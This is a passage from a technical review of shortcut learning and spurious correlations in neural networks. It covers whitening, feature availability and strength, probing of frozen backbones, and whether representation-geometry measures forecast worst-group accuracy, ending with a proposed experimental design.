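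Whitening removes the advantage that features along high-variance directions have. It centres the representation, rotates it onto its principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every λ_k becomes 1. It needs no group labels and no knowledge of which feature is spurious.

Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which a stretched spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time, then tested on data without the correlation. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates than examples, it was less accurate but still much better than ordinary training. Plain whitening did poorly when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples, because some noise directions then have almost no variance in the sample and whitening magnifies them. A shrinkage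 estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before whitening, reduces this problem.

On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted new heads to the training representations of fine-tuned networks, with classes weighted equally. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also did 23.6 points better than standardization, which gives each neuron a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between neurons. Worst-group accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA but barely changed on MultiNLI, even though the MultiNLI head relied less on strong directions after whitening. They suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not be a strong feature and may sometimes be needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

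Whitening therefore helps only when the spurious feature is the stronger one. If the core feature were stronger, removing its advantage could do harm.

It also becomes less effective as the correlation approaches 100%. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened maximum-margin classifier approaches with many examples and even more noise coordinates. The next table uses their formula with the simulation's settings, where the core feature is about ±1, the spurious feature is about ±5, and each has a little noise. Each contribution is a feature's weight times its typical size.

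| Share of training examples where the features match | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Approaching 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When there are no exceptions, whitening can at best move the classifier from following the shortcut to a tie between the shortcut and the other feature. The theorem covers only correlations below 1.

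In the noise-free example with perfect alignment, whitening doesn't change the classifier. The training images lie on a single line, with variance 26 along it and 0 perpendicular to it. Whitening can rescale the variation along the line but can't recover any in the other direction. In the original coordinates, the weights are still 1/26 and 5/26, and the margin in a conflict is still −24/26. The images contain no information about which coordinate defines the label, so identifying it requires exceptions to the alignment, other data or an outside assumption about which feature matters.

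A classifier can also follow a shortcut because it holds for most of the data, and not only because of margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies data that form clusters, with most examples in the clusters where the shortcut holds. If the loss is squared error and the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction has magnitude π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the noise variance in each direction. For shares of 95% and 5%, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83 when σ² = 0.01, but 0.49 and 0.05 when σ² = 1. With noisy data, the larger cluster's direction gets much more weight because fitting that cluster reduces the average error more.

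Whitening wouldn't change that result, because least squares without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation. Lim and colleagues also show that a shortcut can remain dominant under spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs. Holstege and colleagues show that, for linear heads on centred data, one version of spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening with a penalty on squared weights.

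### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that affect which feature a network uses. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct training label. Its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They raised availability by amplifying a feature and lowered it by passing the feature through random nonlinear layers.

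A less reliable feature may still add information, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. In their synthetic data, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%. Networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the two were equally predictive but the shortcut was amplified more. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

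Linear models had almost no bias toward the stronger feature. The maximum-margin result doesn't apply to them here because Hermann and colleagues' classes overlapped and there were no noise coordinates with which to memorize the exceptions, so no linear head could classify every training example correctly. In that case, a single head minimizes the logistic loss, and stretching a feature shrinks its weight in proportion without changing the predictions. A feature's strength affects a linear head when several heads fit the data perfectly, when training stops early, or when there is a penalty on the weights.

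A theorem shows that very wide linear networks are unbiased toward available features, but only in a narrow sense. In the function that the theorem gives for such a network, a feature amplified five times as much as an equally predictive one still contributes 25 times as much to the output. According to an approximate analysis, a wide network with one layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and average distance from the decision boundary. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% overtakes a core feature with 90% once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much.

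Experiments on images support the idea that size contributes to availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

In experiments on Waterbirds images that kept the bird's predictivity at 99% but varied the background's, accuracy on images whose background didn't match the label fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would as the background became more predictive. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on those images. These three changes alter the features' availability while holding their correlation with the label fixed, so they are better evidence of availability's effect than a comparison between datasets would be.

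Lim and colleagues estimated how predictive and how available features are in existing datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Shortcuts were less predictive than core features but more available, as the theory requires.

### Contests between 37 text features

A 2026 study of feature strength on the forum LessWrong tested whether one number per feature could predict which of two features a classifier would follow. It used 37 binary features of text, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, contains code, or makes a false claim. In each comparison, two features were perfectly correlated in the training data. For example, one class was Spanish code and the other was English prose. The classifier's labels for Spanish prose and English code then showed whether it had learned the language or the presence of code.

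All four combinations were possible for 663 of the pairs. The author ran each pair with the correlation in both directions, which gave 1,326 contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. One classifier was the fully fine-tuned model, and another was a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage.

The size of a win is the average log-odds that the classifier gives to the winning feature's answer on the test passages. The study assigns each feature a strength so that the difference between two features' strengths approximates the size of the win, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a result. A difference of 5 corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1.

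Feature strengths estimated from all pairs but one predicted the winner of the held-out pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third. These results are good evidence that a feature's chances of winning depend mostly on the feature itself rather than on its opponent.

For probes, strength closely followed the activation difference, the distance between the model's average activations with and without the feature. This is because a strongly regularized probe points roughly from one class average to the other, so when the features conflict, its output is proportional to the difference between their squared activation differences. In the two-coordinate example, half the distance between averages is 1 for the bird and 5 for the background, which gives 1² − 5² = −24.

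The relationship was weaker for fine-tuning. The rank correlation between activation difference and strength was 0.63 for activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 at the final token, just before the model answers. Some features, such as a random string inserted once, hardly changed the average activations but had a large effect on the fine-tuned model. The variance a feature accounts for in a pretrained representation is therefore a better guide to what a new linear head will use than to what the whole network will use after fine-tuning.

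Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest features. A lie detector trained on examples where lying correlates with a stylistic feature would probably learn the style instead. Making the losing feature more intense, such as by making every sentence an outrageous lie, raised its log-odds by about 3.7 on average for fine-tuning but only 0.22 for probes. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuning but barely affected probes.

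Exceptions in the training data helped both, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share, as in the example with private coordinates. Adding a whole group of exceptions, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, corrected predictions on the remaining group in 69% of cases, but generally failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7.

A single strength score for each feature does not fully predict which one a classifier will follow. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but when trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it followed confidence. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on features of nearly equal strength, the model ended up giving the same answer for almost every passage. Probes and fine-tuning also agreed less with six correlated features than with two.

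An automated research system carried out most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct. The author worries most about how language models generated the passages.

### A new head on a robust network's backbone

If new heads tend to rely on strong features, a network's own accuracy may be a poor guide to how its backbone would behave with a different head. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested this on CelebA with ResNet-18 by training networks with several methods, freezing the backbones and fitting new heads to the original biased training data. DFR instead fits the new head to balanced data.

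They also trained versions with a penalty on the squared distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. This penalty directly weakens the gender feature within each class. In a separate test, they continued training each whole network with ERM for 30 passes through the biased data.

| Training method | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head on biased data | Worst group, after further ERM | Gender probe |
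|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

Group DRO with its own head is far more robust than ERM, but the two are almost equal when given a new head trained on biased data. So group DRO had not made the backbone resistant to biased training, which fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that most of its advantage is in the head. The core feature was still available, since heads fitted to balanced data scored between about 79% and 84% across the backbones.

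Group DRO's original head had high worst-group accuracy, which suggests that it relied on gender much less than the new head did. The drop from 86.3% to 40.7% doesn't show that the original head used gender. The probe's 92.5% shows only that gender was decodable, and two backbones with similar scores can still have different representations.

The drop also cannot be attributed entirely to gender. Only about 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair, so training a head on the original data can bias it toward predicting "not blond" whatever the person's gender. Fitting new heads with blond and non-blond images weighted equally, but with hair colour still correlated with gender, would separate these explanations. Deng and colleagues add that differences in optimization and in the strength of the hair-colour signal could affect the result.

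The penalty raised the new head's score by 23.4 points, which is better evidence that the strength of the gender feature matters. In the two-coordinate example, shrinking the background from ±5 to ±0.5 would change the margin in a conflict from −24/26 to +0.6, although a probe could still decode the background perfectly. The real penalty was less selective, lowering the accuracy of a lipstick probe on the group DRO backbone from 88.4% to 67.8%, but it hardly changed the accuracy of a probe for narrow eyes, which are almost uncorrelated with gender.

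The protection mostly disappeared when the backbone could also change. After further ERM training, group DRO scored 44.4% with the penalty, only 1.8 points more than without it. DFR kept more of its robustness with the penalty, scoring 63.5% compared with 43.7% without it, but the standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs makes the size of that benefit uncertain.

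## Whether the measures forecast failure under a shift

A measure that forecasts failure must rank trained networks by their accuracy after a shift, before the data change. Several studies have tested this by computing measures on many networks, layers or training checkpoints and comparing them with accuracy after a shift. Nearly all of these studies used new classes or corrupted images, so their results may not apply to shifts that break a spurious correlation.

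### Manifold capacity

Chou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison between networks. Their main measures describe object manifolds, where an object manifold is the set of points a network uses to represent images of one class, with the space between the points filled in.

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds. Suppose we project two clouds onto n random directions and check whether a linear classifier can still tell them apart. N_crit is the smallest n for which the classifier succeeds at least half the time. Capacity is P/N_crit, where P is the number of clouds.

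In the two-coordinate example, the waterbirds form a line from (1, −5) to (1, 5), and the landbirds form a parallel line at c = −1. When the two lines are projected onto a random direction, they don't overlap only if that direction is within 11.3 degrees of the bird axis, which happens 12.6% of the time. N_crit is therefore 2 and the capacity is 1. If the background coordinate were ±0.5 instead of ±5, the representation would still encode the bird and the background perfectly, but 70.5% of directions would separate the lines, so N_crit would be 1 and the capacity 2.

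The theory breaks N_crit into three properties of the clouds:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies. Unlike the participation ratio, it gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, D = 9 gives N_crit = 10, and halving D halves N_crit.

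A low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but it can hurt performance on new classes. A network that gave every dog the same representation could separate dogs from cats perfectly, but a new head could not use that representation to tell breeds apart. Chou and colleagues therefore expect networks with higher D and Ψ to do better on new classes, as long as their ordinary accuracy is similar. This condition is necessary because untrained networks also have very high dimension but generalize poorly.

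For spurious correlations, the same reasoning can give the wrong answer. In the two-coordinate example, all the variation within each class comes from the background. A network that discarded the background would shrink each class to a point. By these measures it would be too compressed, even though a change of background could not affect its predictions.

### New classes after training on CIFAR-10

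Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10. For each combination of architecture and optimizer, they trained up to 48 networks, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. The new classes came from either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

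The next table gives the correlation between each measure, computed on CIFAR-10 test images, and accuracy on the new classes. The correlations come from the heat map on the conference poster by Chou and colleagues, which covers 16 combinations of architecture, optimizer and new dataset.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
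| Neural collapse score (lower means more collapsed) | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Numerical rank within classes | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio within classes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

This is strong evidence that the geometry of a class predicts performance on new classes among networks with similar accuracy. Test accuracy had the strongest correlation of any measure for VGG-19 trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simpler of the two optimizers). But that correlation was negative, while for ResNet-18 trained with the optimizer AdamW it was strongly positive. Someone with a new type of network therefore wouldn't know whether higher test accuracy predicts better or worse performance on new classes.

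The more elaborate theory adds less than the ranges suggest. The ordinary participation ratio was within 0.06 of effective dimension in 12 of the 16 combinations. It did much worse in only two, VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW.

The networks also differed in weight decay, which Zhang and Bottou found can raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 while greatly lowering it on CIFAR-100. Effective dimension may therefore partly reflect differences in weight decay. It would still be useful for a downloaded network whose training recipe is unknown. Comparing networks trained with the same weight decay would show whether the measure adds anything when the recipe is known.

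### Corrupted images

When the researchers tested the original heads on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every type of corruption.

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) had already found that one change in training can affect accuracy under the two shifts in opposite ways. They varied how far training changes a network's features, from lazy to very rich. Richer training kept improving accuracy on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 classes improved at first but dropped sharply when training became extremely rich.

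A measure of how rich the training was would therefore predict success on corrupted images but, past a certain point, failure on new classes. The geometric explanation also differed by architecture. On the CIFAR-100 images, the drop came with a larger radius in VGG-11 but a higher dimension in ResNet-18.

### Choosing between public ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues also tested the measures on pretrained weights from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets, v1 and v2, for each of 20 image architectures. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, with a new linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone. They made a prediction only when both effective dimension and utility favoured the same set by more than the estimated error.

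The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

The two percentages seem to cover different comparisons. The paper's text describes predictions for 15 pairs of weights, but its table lists only 14, which make 126 comparisons across nine datasets. The poster includes the missing pair, for a ResNeXt, and 5 of its 9 predictions were right. Adding that pair gives 97 correct predictions out of 135, or 72%. The 37.22% for ImageNet accuracy matches 67 of 180, which would cover all 20 pairs.

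A rule that is right 37% of the time is also informative if reversed. Always choosing the weights with *lower* ImageNet accuracy would be right about 63% of the time over all 20 pairs. On the 126 comparisons in the paper's table, it would do better still:

| Architectures | Pairs | Geometric prediction right | Less accurate weights better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 8 | 58 of 72 | 58 of 72 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
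| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 2 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| WideResNet | 1 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 85 of 126 (67%) |

The geometric measures favoured v1 in every pair except the WideResNet, so their whole advantage over the reversed rule comes from one architecture. They correctly identified that exception, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons on all nine datasets use the same two backbones.

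For transformers, the predictions were worse than guessing. Only 1 of 9 was right for ViT-H/14, the largest, and following them would have given 59.6% on iNaturalist instead of 69.8%. ViT-L/16 had the largest difference in effective dimension of any pair, 9.56 against 6.49, but the prediction was right for only 4 of 9 datasets. In the transformer pairs, unlike the others, v1 is a backbone pretrained on other data with only its head fitted to ImageNet. v2 is the same backbone after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of all three transformers, but it usually improved the features of the largest.

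Other measures and pairs of measures, including participation ratio and neural collapse, were right 62% to 76% of the time. Some did slightly better than dimension and utility together, so the test doesn't identify a single best measure. The choice of weights mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on flowers or cars, because both sets reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

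### Rank and collapse from layer to layer

Earlier evidence linking rank to accuracy on new classes came from comparing layers within a network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to every layer. In VGG-19, the probe on layer 7 already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and the researchers call the remaining layers the tunnel. Through the tunnel, the numerical rank of the representations fell to about the number of training classes, and probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 became less accurate. In most experiments, the best layer for these new classes was the last one before the tunnel.

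This is good evidence that later layers discard information needed for recognizing new classes. It is weaker evidence that rank can forecast performance, because any other quantity that falls with depth would show the same correlation. Comparing separate trained networks avoids this problem. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Chou and colleagues, numerical rank always correlated positively with accuracy on new classes, but the correlation was sometimes as low as 0.30.

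Tunnels are also less common in networks trained on larger and more varied data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures tunnel strength by dividing the accuracy of a new-class probe on the last layer before the head by that of the best probe on any layer. Averaged over eight datasets, the last layer retained less than 80% of the best accuracy in 39 of 64 networks and at least 95% in 4.

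Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. More training classes and higher image resolution also helped. Among widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. It is also the usual backbone in studies of Waterbirds, so results from it may not extend to newer backbones.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) shows that a pattern found within individual networks can fail to hold when different networks are compared. The study compared two versions of networks trained on ImageNet-100, each with a projector between the backbone and the head. One version had a trainable classifier, and the other had a classifier fixed in advance. Transfer error was the average error of new probes on eight other datasets.

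| Classifier | Probed part | Collapse score (lower means more collapsed) | ImageNet-100 error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed | Backbone | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |
| Trainable | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Trainable | Backbone | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |

Within each network, the more collapsed part did better on the original classes and much worse on new ones. But of the two backbones, the more collapsed one had the lower transfer error, so someone who chose the backbone with less collapse would have picked the one with the higher transfer error.

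Results on strongly collapsed layers may have little relevance to the usual spurious-correlation benchmarks, because Hill and colleagues found no clear collapse on four of them.

### Neighbour graphs during training

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia looked for signs of robustness in how images of a class connect to their nearest neighbours. They tested mainly on corrupted images, but also on new CIFAR-10 test sets, which use the same labels but different photographs. They compared checkpoints saved during training rather than separately trained networks.

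For each class, they link two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours and give closer pairs a greater weight. They then compute two measures:

- **Torsion** is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. It tends to be higher when there are many alternative routes through the graph.
- **Curvature** is 1 − W/d for each link, averaged over the graph. W is the average distance one must move the neighbours of one image to turn them into the neighbours of the other, and d is the distance between the two images.

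For three images linked in a chain, the non-zero eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the torsion is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the curvature is 0. Linking the two ends makes a triangle, which has a torsion of ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 and a curvature of 0.5.

Hazratian and Zia expected robust checkpoints to have low torsion and high curvature. As they expected, accuracy on shifted CIFAR images had a rank correlation of −0.88 with torsion and 0.68 with curvature. When they shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs, the correlations disappeared or reversed, which suggests that the measures depend on how the classes are arranged.

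However, simpler measures did at least as well. The average length of the representations had a correlation of −0.91 with accuracy, and anisotropy, which is high when the representations favour a few directions, had a correlation of 0.93. More concentrated representations therefore went with better accuracy here, the reverse of the usual pattern for new classes.

Both results may mainly reflect training time. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the shifted images, 89.8%, was from epoch 199, the latest listed. Choosing by torsion led to the same checkpoint, but so would always choosing the latest. Choosing by curvature alone led to epoch 60, with 71.3% accuracy, and using a score that combined the two led to epoch 160, with 86.3%. The comparison with other measures also omits ordinary test accuracy, which was the best predictor for corrupted images in the study by Chou and colleagues.

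Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images from another dataset, is a better test because the most accurate checkpoint on it came from epoch 40. The checkpoints chosen using torsion and curvature, from epochs 20 and 60 respectively, were both within 0.6 points of the best accuracy, which was only 33.0%.

### The missing test for spurious correlations

No published study appears to have correlated effective rank, participation ratio, manifold dimension or concept counts with worst-group accuracy across a large set of models. The closest studies in earlier sections examined other quantities. Izmailov and colleagues compared average accuracy with DFR scores, and Ding and colleagues tested similarity indices on 100 copies of BERT.

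*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) comes close with two measures of a different kind. One, which it calls alignment, is how close together a network places images that share a class but differ in the spurious feature. The other estimates how much information the representation carries about the class and about the spurious feature. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between colour and digit in training, alignment worsened and worst-group accuracy fell. Both measures also tracked worst-group accuracy on other datasets.

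Good alignment means less variation between the groups within a class. In the two-coordinate example, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land are 10 units apart. Deleting the background would reduce that distance to 0, but it would also lower the within-class dimension that predicts success on new classes. The two findings are compatible if a network can align the groups while keeping other variation, such as differences between species. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a high manifold dimension predicts robustness to spurious correlations.

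Alignment also has limits as a forecast. Deleting the bird instead of the background leaves the distance at 10, so alignment can't detect the loss of the core feature. The coloured-digit experiment also changed the training data, which could have affected alignment and accuracy separately. Anyone with the labels needed to compute alignment on held-out images could compute worst-group accuracy directly.

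### Benchmarks that disagree

Even if a measure correlates strongly with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, it might not do so on other benchmarks, because the methods that are robust on one benchmark may not be robust on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared results that Yang and colleagues had reported for 22 training methods. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different contexts, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

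Part of the reason is that a spurious correlation isn't always what makes the worst group difficult. Bell and colleagues estimate its contribution by training one network with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. They compute

K = log(P_reweighted / P_ERM),

where each P is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels of the worst group. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

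| Benchmark | K | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | DFR | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | Group DRO | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | Group DRO | 75.6% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal | 37.8% |

LISA blends selected pairs of training examples, and focal loss gives more weight to examples that a network predicts poorly. LISA ranked first on Waterbirds, but DFR had led there in the earlier comparison, so the top of the ranking seems unstable even on one dataset.

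K is negative for NICO++, so reweighting made the worst group's correct labels less likely. Low worst-group accuracy there probably reflects something other than a shortcut. A richness measure could predict this low accuracy by detecting generally poor features, even if it doesn't measure reliance on spurious correlations.

Bell and colleagues also propose three requirements for a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar K should rank methods similarly. MultiNLI fails the last requirement, which may help explain why whitening and balanced groups worked less well there than on Waterbirds. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three.

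These disagreements are about training methods, not backbones, and several of the methods mainly change the head. Rankings of backbones might agree better, but nobody seems to have checked.

### A decisive experiment

A direct test of whether richness measures forecast failure under spurious correlations could work as follows:

1. Choose several datasets on which the shortcut clearly matters, such as Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Add stacked or coloured digits with adjustable correlations, using networks trained from random weights.
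2. On each dataset, train networks with many combinations of architecture, pretraining, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and augmentation, and several seeds for each.
3. Compute every measure on the same held-out images for all the networks. Use images from the training distribution, since a forecast can't rely on data where the correlation is already broken. Repeat on balanced images to see how much the choice matters.
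4. Record worst-group accuracy with the original head, with a DFR head, and with a new head fitted to biased data.
5. Fix the direction and form of each prediction on some datasets and architectures, then test it on others.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 85 independent networks. Networks trained from one recipe with different seeds are not fully independent, so each dataset would need about 85 recipes. That is close to the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and on CelebA. Computing the richness measures on a collection like that would be a first step that takes little compute.

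The three heads are needed because the results could depend on the head. The eight ResNet-50s that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, for example, differed widely in worst-group accuracy with their original heads but little after DFR. A measure of the backbone might predict the DFR score well and the original score badly. Fitting many heads to each backbone would show how much of the variation in worst-group accuracy comes from the head, which no measure of the backbone could predict.

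Each measure must also add something to average accuracy, which already predicts DFR scores on most datasets. A partial correlation tests this. If r_mw is the correlation between the measure and worst-group accuracy, r_ma the one between the measure and average accuracy, and r_aw the one between average and worst-group accuracy, then the correlation that remains after accounting for average accuracy is

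(r_mw − r_ma × r_aw) / √((1 − r_ma²)(1 − r_aw²)).

If r_mw is 0.6, r_ma is 0.8 and r_aw is 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.09, although an r_mw of 0.6 would look impressive alone. The same calculation can control for weight decay or network size.

For anyone choosing a model, the most useful test would compare the worst-group accuracy of networks chosen using each measure with that of the network chosen using average accuracy. A small improvement that held on unseen datasets would be more useful than a high correlation on Waterbirds alone. Researchers would still need an intervention, such as the deletion test described earlier, to learn why a measure works.
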